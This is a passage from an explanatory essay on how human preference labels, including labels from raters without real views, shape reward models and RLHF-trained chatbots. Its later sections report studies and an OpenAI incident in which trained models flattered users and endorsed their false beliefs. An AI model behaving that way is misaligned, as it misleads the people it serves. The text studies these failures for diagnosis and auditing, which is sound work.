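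In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, the ratio varied more between themes than between raters, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. They reasonably conclude that a developer can't fix the problem by screening out certain kinds of people. But the differences between themes are another reason for caution, because a theme whose prompts differ widely in harm would produce high ratios even if every rater were perfectly consistent.

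The paper reports that leaving out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives different numbers. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent raters did so on 11.

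Seventeen reversals among PluriHarms's 150 prompts is 11.3%. Adding the 11 from removing the consistent raters gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close enough to the reported figure to suggest that the researchers combined the two counts. If so, the total includes the effect of a change no developer would want to make, and it may count some prompts twice. Seventeen would be about 18.6% if the analysis had covered only 91 prompts, but the paper doesn't mention leaving any out. The best-supported figure for removing inconsistent raters is 11.3%. That analysis removed everyone above the median for inconsistency, or half the raters, although the discussion section describes them as "only the most inconsistent".

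Some reversals would have happened anyway, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts about 48% of the time. Drawing many panels reduces this problem, but a fair test would also show how many verdicts change when the researchers remove a random half of the raters.

### Could it all be inattention?

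Inattention could explain many of these results. Clearer tasks and better screening would then remove most of the inconsistency, and there would be little need to discuss missing preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. They add that the inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content, which would be surprising if carelessness were the only cause.

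The results aren't reported separately for raters who passed attention checks, and a rater who passes a check early on may be skimming by her hundredth prompt. The link with content is also weaker than it sounds, because in PRISM it comes partly from the coding rules, and because people are especially likely to click through greetings without thinking.

Their best evidence is in PluriHarms. Two of the prompts asked harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% for the app and reactor pairs. The same people rated all three pairs, so random clicking can't be the main explanation for the larger gaps. But a rater who skims would still see that a question about someone's degree is harmless, and could then score erratically on prompts that need thought.

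Evidence also suggests that PluriHarms scores reflect something lasting about the raters. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, a rater's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict her scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it predicted individual scores from the group's average scores instead. If raters had scored at random, their own scores would not have helped. However, the model may mostly have learned whether a rater tends to score high or low, so this doesn't show that she has a view on each subject.

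Separating the causes would take an experiment designed for it. Each cause predicts a different pattern when the developer repeats a question, rewords it, or changes something else:

| Cause | Same question again | Equivalent wording | What else to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held preference | Mostly the same answer | Mostly the same answer | See whether it predicts her choices elsewhere |
| No view | Answer varies, unless she follows a cue | Answer varies about as much | Offer "I have no view" and see whether she takes it |
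| Constructed preference | Answer varies if another consideration comes to mind | Answer shifts, often in the same direction as other raters' | Name one consideration to judge by |
| Haste | Answer varies | Answer varies | Give her fewer items and more time |
| Different reading of the question | Same answer | Usually the same answer | Ask about each possible meaning separately |

To test for haste, the developer could randomly give some raters 30 prompts and others 150, then compare how often each group contradicts itself on repeated items. If the groups contradict themselves equally often, tiredness is probably not the main cause. Response times would also help, but they are harder to interpret because a fast answer could come from a careless rater or one who has already made up her mind.

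Telling a constructed preference from a missing one is harder, because both can change from one occasion to the next. Asking raters about a specific consideration may separate them. Suppose a developer shows raters the chatbot's neutral reply about Kanye West on two occasions, asking one group how good the reply is and another how fair it is to people on both sides. If the first group's scores change a lot between occasions and the second group's hardly change, the raters probably had views about fairness that didn't always come to mind. If both groups' scores change equally, the raters may not have had much of a preference, at least about fairness. Trying several considerations would make that conclusion safer, but each added instruction also narrows the question, and the developer still wouldn't know how much weight the raters would give to fairness.

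## Working out what a reward model learns from mixed answers

Few developers can run such tests on every item, so they usually train a reward model on labels without knowing what produced them. They can still estimate what the model will learn if they make assumptions about how raters with no view choose.

Let q be the share of raters with no view of a pair of answers. Those who have a view choose A with probability p, and the rest choose A with probability c. Then

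share of labels for A = (1 − q)p + qc

A reward model that fits these labels learns the log-odds of this share, whatever produced the share. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training with the Bradley–Terry formula brings the model's predicted percentages as close as possible to the observed ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores reproduces the observed percentages exactly, training on enough labels will recover those percentages.

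Developers rarely have many labels for one pair, so the model pools labels from similar pairs. It's therefore best to read p, q and c as averages over a type of pair, such as two political answers where only one takes a side.

### When raters without a view choose at random

Suppose half the raters have a view and 80% of those raters choose A, while the other half toss a coin. A's share is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. The reward model still scores A higher, because coin tosses can't reverse a majority, but the reward gap falls from 1.39 (the log-odds of 80%) to 0.62 (the log-odds of 65%).

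How much this dilution matters depends on the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of training, in which training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the full gap multiplies these odds by 4 and the diluted gap multiplies them by 1.9. If β is 0.1, the factors are about a million and about 490, so the model will probably favour A strongly in both cases.

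Dilution also changes how much qualities count relative to each other. If raters have firm views about politeness but mostly guess about political balance, the reward model will give balance too little weight. It could then prefer a polite but slanted answer that people with views on both would reject.

Random choices also make the direction harder to detect. They cut A's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 15, and the number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that lead. This multiplies the number by about 1/(1 − q)², or four when q is 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 20 labels without the coin-tossers and about 85 with them. If nine raters in ten had no view, the developer would need about 100 times as many labels as with no coin-tossers.

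### One percentage, many populations

The same 65% share, and so the same reward gap of 0.62, could come from raters who each lean slightly towards A and pick it 65% of the time. It could also come from 65 people in 100 who firmly prefer A and 35 who firmly prefer B, or from 30 who firmly prefer A and 70 who choose at random.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if raters without a view choose either answer with equal probability, their share of all raters could be anything from zero to twice the losing answer's share of the labels. Here B has 35% of the labels, and since raters without a view give half their labels to B, they can make up at most 70% of raters. No statistical test on single, anonymous labels can reliably distinguish the possibilities, however many labels there are.

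Even this upper limit assumes that raters without a view are equally likely to pick either answer. If they lean towards A because it sounds more cautious, all of the raters could lack a view and still pick A 65% of the time.

Comparisons among three answers might reveal that some raters are tossing coins, but only if raters with a view follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose those with a view choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The formula then implies that they choose A over C 94% of the time. If half of all raters toss coins, the three shares become 65%, 65% and 72%. Scores that fit the first two would predict 78% for the third, so no set of scores fits all three. However, groups with firm and different preferences can also cause this mismatch. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of groups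 that each follow one.

### When raters without a view share a cue

Now suppose raters with a view choose A 70% of the time, and the rest choose it only 20% of the time because B is longer. The table compares this with coin-tossing:

| Raters with no view | A's share, coin-tossing | Reward gap | A's share, favouring length | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 | 60% | 0.41 |
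| 40% | 62% | 0.49 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 80% | 54% | 0.16 | 30% | −0.85 |

Suppose 70% of raters with a view prefer A, while raters without a view follow a cue that leads them to choose A only 20% of the time. B then wins once more than 40% of raters have no view. If the cue were weaker, and raters without a view chose A 40% of the time, B would win only once they made up more than two-thirds of all raters. In general, if a majority p of raters with a view prefer A, and those without a view choose A at a rate c below 0.5, B wins when the share of raters without a view, q, exceeds (p − 0.5)/(p − c).

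Collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely. If 60% of raters have no view, B receives 60% of the labels on average, so B is more likely to win a vote among 101 raters than among 11.

A developer might try to balance the data so that the better answer, meaning the one that most raters with a view prefer, is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest. With 60% of raters following length, the better answer then wins 76% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter. Its overall share is 58%, which looks weak but correct. But the reward model can read both answers and learn a separate bonus for length. Scores that fit these percentages give the better answer an advantage of 0.37 and the longer answer an advantage of 0.78. The language model would then gain more reward from writing a longer answer than from writing the better one.

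Randomising the positions of the answers works better. A reward model that scores each answer on its own isn't given any information about which one was on the left, so position adds only noise.

### Whether errors cancel in large groups

A defence of public opinion from political science also applies to labels. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that the American public's collective opinion is mostly stable and responds sensibly to events, even though individuals often give inconsistent answers. Random errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the average reflects the people who know something or have lasting views. Condorcet's jury theorem supports a similar hope for majority votes. In the coin-toss example, a vote of 11 raters favours A about 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 99.9%.

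Both arguments hold only if a shared cue doesn't push raters' errors in the same direction. Raters who never speak to one another can still violate this condition, because they all see the same two answers. If many of them pick the longer answer because of its length, their mistakes add up. The jury theorem also requires raters to be right more than half the time on average, and a strong cue can push them below that.

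In real elections, voters' errors don't fully cancel. In 1996 the political scientist Larry Bartels compared American presidential election results with estimates of how people would have voted if fully informed. Incumbents did almost five percentage points better in the actual results. This estimate depends on the assumption that uninformed people, if informed, would vote like informed people with similar backgrounds, but it suggests that uninformed voters share some tendencies.

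Ghafouri and colleagues consider a similar defence of current practice, that inconsistencies are small and average out at scale. They reply that some errors are systematic, and cite the link they found between inconsistency and leniency. That link is weak evidence, but their reply doesn't depend on it, since any cue that sways raters in the same direction and that the reward model can detect would also produce systematic errors. They accept that nobody yet knows how much these errors affect finished models.

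It seems reasonable to expect influences such as a rater's mood or the position of an answer to cancel out, because they vary at random between comparisons and leave no trace in the text. There is much less reason to expect this of an answer's length, confidence or tone.

### Conditions the reward model can't see

A rater's mood, income and reading of the instructions can all change a label, but a reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such influences hidden context. A constructed preference fits this description well, because the model has no record of which consideration came to the rater's mind.

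A standard reward model trained on comparisons made under mixed conditions provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is roughly the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels and raters who compare every pair equally often.

Borda count mostly ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes and the information is worth 10 points to each of them, but it annoys everyone else and is worth −1 point to them. The information is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of students prefer something else, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score.

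People who barely care can also decide the ranking. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, winning about 50.3% of comparisons with each other length, although they have the lowest average value to the three groups.

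Random guessing doesn't change the ranking if the same share of raters guesses on every pair, because every Borda count then moves the same proportion of the way towards 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for noise that affects all answers alike. But if the share varies between pairs, even unbiased guessing can change which answer ranks first. Suppose A beats B 60–40, and A and B each beat C 90–10. A has the highest Borda count at 75%, and B is second at 65%. Then suppose the developer sends only the A–C comparisons to another group of raters, 80% of whom have no view and guess at random. If the other 20% still favour A 90–10, A beats C by just 58–42 and its Borda count drops to 59%. B now ranks first, even though A still wins both of its comparisons.

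Developers can also change the ranking by choosing which answers to show raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three possible answers. When the third answer's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, the ranking of the other two reverses, even with unlimited labels. Their result is for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they say similar conclusions hold for RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly describes a reward learned from comparisons as "partially identified, aggregation-dependent" and limited by which comparisons the data cover.

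To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested these models on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores when the researchers used only the helpfulness labels, and 77% when they used only the harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when they combined the two sets without marking which labels were which.

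The method therefore detected a large difference in instructions that the researchers already knew about. It is less clear whether it could detect raters who have no view. A wide range of scores might mean that raters have opposite preferences or that they are guessing, and single labels on a pair look the same in both cases.

### How reward models score divided items

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied what reward models do when raters disagree about the same pair of answers. It used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

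Ideally, a reward model would give divided pairs a small gap, but standard models gave them gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed. For example, a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores had an average gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on divided ones. The gap was 1.34 where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

Pairs that most raters called a tie are perhaps more relevant to missing preferences. The same model gave these an average gap of 0.86. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning when most raters saw a tie, compared with 79% on agreed pairs. These figures overstate the problem somewhat because the measure always uses the higher-scoring answer, so even a model with small random errors would average above 50%.

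This happens partly because developers often take a majority vote before training. In the coin-toss example, A receives 65% of individual labels but wins 76% of majority votes among five raters, so the gap the model learns rises from 0.62 to 1.18. In the length example with 60% of raters having no view, voting also strengthens the wrong result, moving the gap from −0.41 to −0.77. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref label instead, the probability the model gave the favoured answer fell to 67% on agreed pairs and 58% on ties. The model became less confident in general, but no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

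One test of whether reward models can detect disagreement among raters treated a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign that raters were divided. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Models that give each answer a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a range of scores got between 0.55 and 0.65, so they beat chance but would still mislabel many pairs. Language models acting as judges had similar trouble. One picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73% of those on which raters agreed.

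Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater errors. Three of them read samples of answer pairs that raters had disagreed on and judged the likely causes, with the option to choose more than one per pair. They cited differences in length for 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and mistakes in the answers for 14% and 24%.

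These figures show what differed between the answers, but they don't establish that the raters had preferences about it. Some raters may prefer short answers and others long ones, or some may prefer short answers while others have no preference and pick the longer one because it looks thorough. The researchers would have needed to ask the raters, or test them again, to find out.

### What a richer noise model needs

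Some people think existing methods can handle mixed answers if developers add parameters to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater or item and learn during training which labels to trust. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view. They reply that a label from someone with no view needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single noise model doesn't distinguish them. A sufficiently detailed model could include a separate component for each, but fitting it is the harder problem because single labels don't contain enough information.

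A reward model can give each rater a reliability, k, and set the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B to k times the reward gap between them. A rater who always guesses has a k of zero. Estimating k requires records of who gave each label, and enough labels from each rater on pairs that other people have also judged. Even then, halving every rater's k and doubling every reward gap leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the model can learn that one rater is noisier than another, but not that all of them guess half the time. Unless k can vary by topic, the model also can't identify a rater who is reliable about cooking but guesses about politics. And if most raters choose the longer answer, the model may estimate that the people with real views are unreliable.

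Knowing which labels came from the same person helps even without full reliability estimates. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover the average reward across groups from anonymous comparisons, but that a developer can partly correct the training objective by pairing each label with another from the same rater.

Saravanan and colleagues find that two additions to the form are enough in their model: asking some raters the same question twice, and letting some raters decline to choose. Repeated questions show how much of the disagreement is persistent. In the coin-toss example, if the raters with a view never waver, two different raters disagree 45.5% of the time. The same rater, asked twice, gives different answers only 25% of the time on average, because only the coin-tossers change their answers. If every rater instead leaned equally towards A, both figures would be 45.5%.

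Letting people decline to answer shows how many have no view. This could distinguish a population in which some people answer at random and the rest have fixed opinions from one in which everyone has a moderately strong leaning. Without that option, telling the two apart would take four rounds of questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses the related problem of identifying hidden groups with different preferences, which requires richer responses than two-way comparisons, such as rankings.

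These results come from mathematics and simulated data. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her memory of the first, and that people decline to answer exactly when they have no preference. Real raters may remember their first answer, and some decline merely to save effort.

The theory also requires a lot of labels. In the simulations, the researchers sorted pairs by whether a developer should average away noise, personalise or ask further questions. By their formulas, guaranteeing the right decision for a single pair with 95% confidence takes about 36,000 ordinary labels, 9,000 repeated ones and 570 with the option to decline. These figures are very cautious, and the method worked well in simulations with 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind. Even to collect that many, developers would usually have to pool similar pairs and hope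 that the same share of raters has no view on each.

Neither addition catches a rater who always picks the longer answer and never declines, because the calculation counts her as having a persistent preference. A developer could identify such a rater by showing raters pairs that differ only in length, but would still have to ask whether she likes long answers or was using length as a substitute for judging them.

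## Checking whose values the trained model carries

A chatbot will answer questions about immigration even if most of its raters had no preference between the answers they compared. Its behaviour on that topic could come from the raters who did have a preference, the base model, a cue such as answer length, or the developer's choices. The source may differ from one topic to the next.

### The raters who do have a view

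A group has more influence than its size suggests if its members are more likely to have a view. Suppose 60% of raters are in group X and 40% in group Y, and they compare two answers, A and B. In X, 30% have a view on which is better, and 30% of those choose A. In Y, 90% have a view, and 80% of those choose A. Raters without a view choose either answer with equal probability.

A then gets 44% of the labels from X and 77% of the labels from Y, or 57% overall. If the members without a view split the same way as those in their group who have one, A would get 30% from X and 80% from Y, or exactly 50% overall. A wins only because more members of the smaller group have a view.

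Offering a "no view" button makes the result more lopsided. If the coin-tossers all decline and the developer drops their responses, Y supplies two-thirds of the remaining labels, and A's share rises to 63%. Every remaining label reflects a real preference, but A's share is even further from the 50% expected from the groups' sizes.

Political scientists have found a similar distortion in opinion polls. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, simulated how Americans would have answered policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 national election surveys if everyone had been fully informed. Because people knew only a modest amount about politics on average, and some groups knew more than others, the real polls could substantially misrepresent public opinion. The public looked more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than an informed public would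 have.

This simulation, like Bartels's election estimates, assumes that uninformed people would come to agree with informed people of similar backgrounds. The 50% figure in the example depends on a similar assumption. The members of X who have a view may have one because the issue affects them personally, so the other 70% might see it differently. Knowledge is also only a rough guide to who has a view.

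*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured which groups' opinions reward models match. Seven open reward models scored every answer option to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views ranked low.

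The developers seem unlikely to have recruited mainly Southerners with little formal education. Perhaps the models gave the options similar scores, which would produce percentages close to an even split. On a yes-or-no question, a model at 50–50 scores 0.95 out of 1 on Elle's measure against a group that splits 55–45, but 0.60 against a group that splits 90–10. Groups with fewer firm views would then seem well represented because their answers and the model's were both close to evenly split. Repeating the comparison with an imaginary model that scores every option equally would show how much of the ranking this explains.

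### The base model

Training with a penalty for leaving the starting point adjusts the base model's habits rather than replacing them. In the ideal case,

final odds of A over B = base odds × e^(gap/β)

where β is again the strength of the penalty. (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

Suppose the base model writes A once for every four times it writes B, or 20% of the time. The table gives A's final share in the earlier coin-toss example, where 80% of raters with a view choose A:

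| Raters tossing coins | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 50% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 0.62 | 32% | 46% | 99% |
| All | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A weak penalty lets even a diluted preference override the base model. But if nobody has a preference, the model keeps writing A 20% of the time, whatever the penalty and however many labels the developer collects on the topic.

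In practice the gap may not be zero, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built from either Llama, Meta's family of language models, or Gemma, Google's. They had each reward model score its entire vocabulary as answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead.

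Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and about communion, such as "love" and "family". As answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed for the worst thing ever. The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before any training on preferences.

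To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the difference between the models shrank during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to reduce the difference substantially. Reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from the Llama- and Gemma-based ones after 100,000. A Llama–Gemma pair trained by other researchers differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, though those researchers deliberately preserved some of the language models' abilities during training.

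The experiments used small models and one-word answers. Few raters in these datasets are likely to have compared "love" with "freedom", so the results mainly concern topics with few or no labels. The results could differ for topics on which many raters choose at random, because those labels would push the reward gap towards zero and reduce the inherited bias.

An inherited bias can count twice if the reward model and the language model come from the same family. Suppose the base model writes A 20% of the time and B the rest of the time, and the reward model's inherited bias makes it score B 0.5 higher than A. With β at 1, training lowers A's share to 13%. Human feedback would seem to have moved the model towards B, although no rater preferred B.

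### Length, confidence and flattery

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined what a reward model learned from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They compared two open reward models, an earlier one trained without the dataset and a later one whose training data included it. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark the texts in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, but not the other 17, which included eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the other features stayed the same.

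Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points in the earlier model and by 0.81 in the later one. The model seems to have learned largely what Anthropic wanted from the labels, but well-written answers kept part of their advantage.

In 26% of all pairs, the later model still scored the answer that the rater had rejected higher. In 8% of all pairs, it did so even though the earlier model had agreed with the rater. Revel and colleagues call such disagreement "alignment resistance", but it may partly reflect labels that raters chose without having a preference. If 52% of the labels were random and the model predicted all the others correctly, it would still disagree with the rater on about half of the random ones, or 26% of all pairs. The true share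 of random labels is probably lower, since the model must also make mistakes on the rest.

GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers also found many pairs indistinguishable on reading them. When it did find a difference, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs where both reward models had also agreed with the rater, but on only 34% of those where both had disagreed. Some raters may have been careless on the pairs where both reward models disagreed with them. But language models learn from similar text, so GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also miss the same things.

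Length is the best-known cue, and some developers have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model scored a wrong answer and a correct one, and the correct answer was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (nearly 480). The oldest model picked out the correct answer no better than chance when it was concise, but did much better when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and seem to have created one towards short answers.

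Confident wording also raised scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all five models tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Mistakes like these are easy to see in maths, but on a question with no right answer, people could easily mistake a bias towards confidence for the raters' preference.

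*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that length, flattery and expressed confidence are correlated and that each carries some information about quality. If a developer removes the reward for length, training may therefore push the model harder towards flattery or confidence.

Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly answers in three datasets endorsed what the user had said, and whether the user's claim was valid:

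| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters picked it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is sensible, since raters in all three favoured agreement with valid factual claims. On moral and personal claims that the grader judged invalid, however, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, and a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally prefer agreement.

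But even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. The 35.5% to 24.9% split in Anthropic's data corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. If a reward model learned that gap for agreeable answers in general, training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by about 35.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Under light training, this happens if answers that agree with the belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if correcting answers have the higher average.

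They tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

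Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still give correcting answers a higher average score. Suppose 55% of raters choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are then −0.11, so correcting answers score higher on average if the Bradley–Terry formula fits these percentages. The tenth pair outweighs the other nine because nearly all raters choose the same answer in it, while they are almost evenly split on the rest.

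A rater may pick an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as users do when they click thumbs-up. They did not test this, but an incident at OpenAI is consistent with it. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI said it believed that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. We can't tell from this account how much the clicks contributed. Some users may also have liked the flattery, in which case the model learned a preference they really had.

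### The developer's own choices

Developers decide which qualities raters should judge, and often what those qualities mean. Kirk and colleagues give the example of LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, whose raters judged safety against objectives derived from Google's AI Principles. Raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, received a list of criteria in order of priority. A rater with no view of her own can follow such a list and produce labels that look consistent.

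When raters have no preference, a rule for doubtful cases determines their labels. Suppose half the raters have a view, and only 30% of that half choose A. The instructions tell raters to pick the more cautious answer when unsure, and that answer is A. If everyone without a view follows the rule, A gets 65% of the labels. Asking the same raters again won't reveal the problem, because they will follow the rule again. However, this is how labelling should work when raters have the role that Coyne calls extension.

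Written values can also have unintended effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward flattery. They had a language model turn the values into grading criteria and trained a small Llama model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 training steps, models agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised a value than when they played it down. Well-meant criteria can therefore encourage flattery, but values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the result doesn't show that such criteria usually do.

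The developer also chooses the base model and sets β. The starting point in the formula is usually a model already trained on example answers, so its odds partly reflect the choices of whoever wrote or selected those examples. The developer therefore probably had some influence even on behaviours that the raters did not affect.

### Auditing a reward model

To find out where a reward model's rankings come from, a developer can compare them with each possible source on items for which it has already measured how stable the raters' preferences are.

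1. Set aside a few hundred pairs of answers that the reward model has not seen in training. Have raters from every relevant group judge each pair at least twice, some weeks apart, with a "no view" option. Sort the pairs into those on which raters repeat themselves and agree, those on which they repeat themselves but disagree with each other, and those on which most change their answers or decline.

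2. Compare the reward model with the consistent raters. Where they agree, it should rank the answers as they do. Where most raters have no view, the reward gap should be small, and a large gap suggests that something other than a common preference produced it.

3. On pairs that divide consistent raters, record how often the reward model's higher-scoring answer is the majority choice in each group. A group that matches much more often than its share of the raters would suggest may simply have had more views.

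4. Generate many answers to each prompt with the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and count how often it takes each position. See whether the reward model favours the more common position. If possible, train another reward model on the same labels from a different base model, as Christian and colleagues did. Where the two rank answers differently, the labels did not settle the matter.

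5. Make copies of answers that differ only in length, in confidence or in whether they endorse the user's opinion, and measure how much the score changes.

6. Ask people who did not label the data to judge the pairs by the written instructions alone. If their choices predict the reward model's rankings where raters had no view, the instructions are a likely source.

Suppose most raters had no view on 200 of the pairs. In these pairs, the reward model scores the longer answer higher 74% of the time, the answer matching the base model's usual position 58% of the time, and the answer chosen by the few consistent raters 52% of the time. If a source had no connection with the rankings, its figure would fall between about 43% and 57% in 19 audits out of 20. Length is therefore the most likely source of the rankings in these pairs. The base model may have had a small influence, and there is little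 sign that the raters had any.

The sources can overlap, however. If the base model usually writes long answers, a preference for length will look inherited. The developer can distinguish the two by including pairs in which the shorter answer takes the base model's usual position. Raters may also be consistent because they follow a cue, so a match with them doesn't prove that the reward model learned their values. Checking whether the raters also favour the edited copies would help.

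A more direct test is to replace the labels on one topic with random ones and train the reward model again. If the new model ranks held-out answers on that topic in much the same way, the original labels probably had little to do with the ranking. This test requires another training run, and labels on related topics may still influence the result, but it measures the effect of changing the labels instead of relying on a correlation.

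The audit should end with the trained language model, because its behaviour depends on how likely it was to give each answer before reinforcement learning, as well as on the reward. The developer can generate answers to the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning and count how often each position appears. If raters had no view on a topic and the counts barely differ, the model's position there most likely comes from its earlier training, and the developer shouldn't attribute it to the raters.

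## Filtering, weighting or setting bounds on unstable answers

An audit may show that many labels on a topic didn't come from anyone's preference. The developer may be unable to return to the raters, but it can still delete the doubtful labels, give them less weight, or keep them and report how much they leave undecided.

Each option needs some record of how consistently raters judge, such as items they judged twice or pairs they saw in both orders. A developer with only one label per item would have to collect some repeat judgments first.

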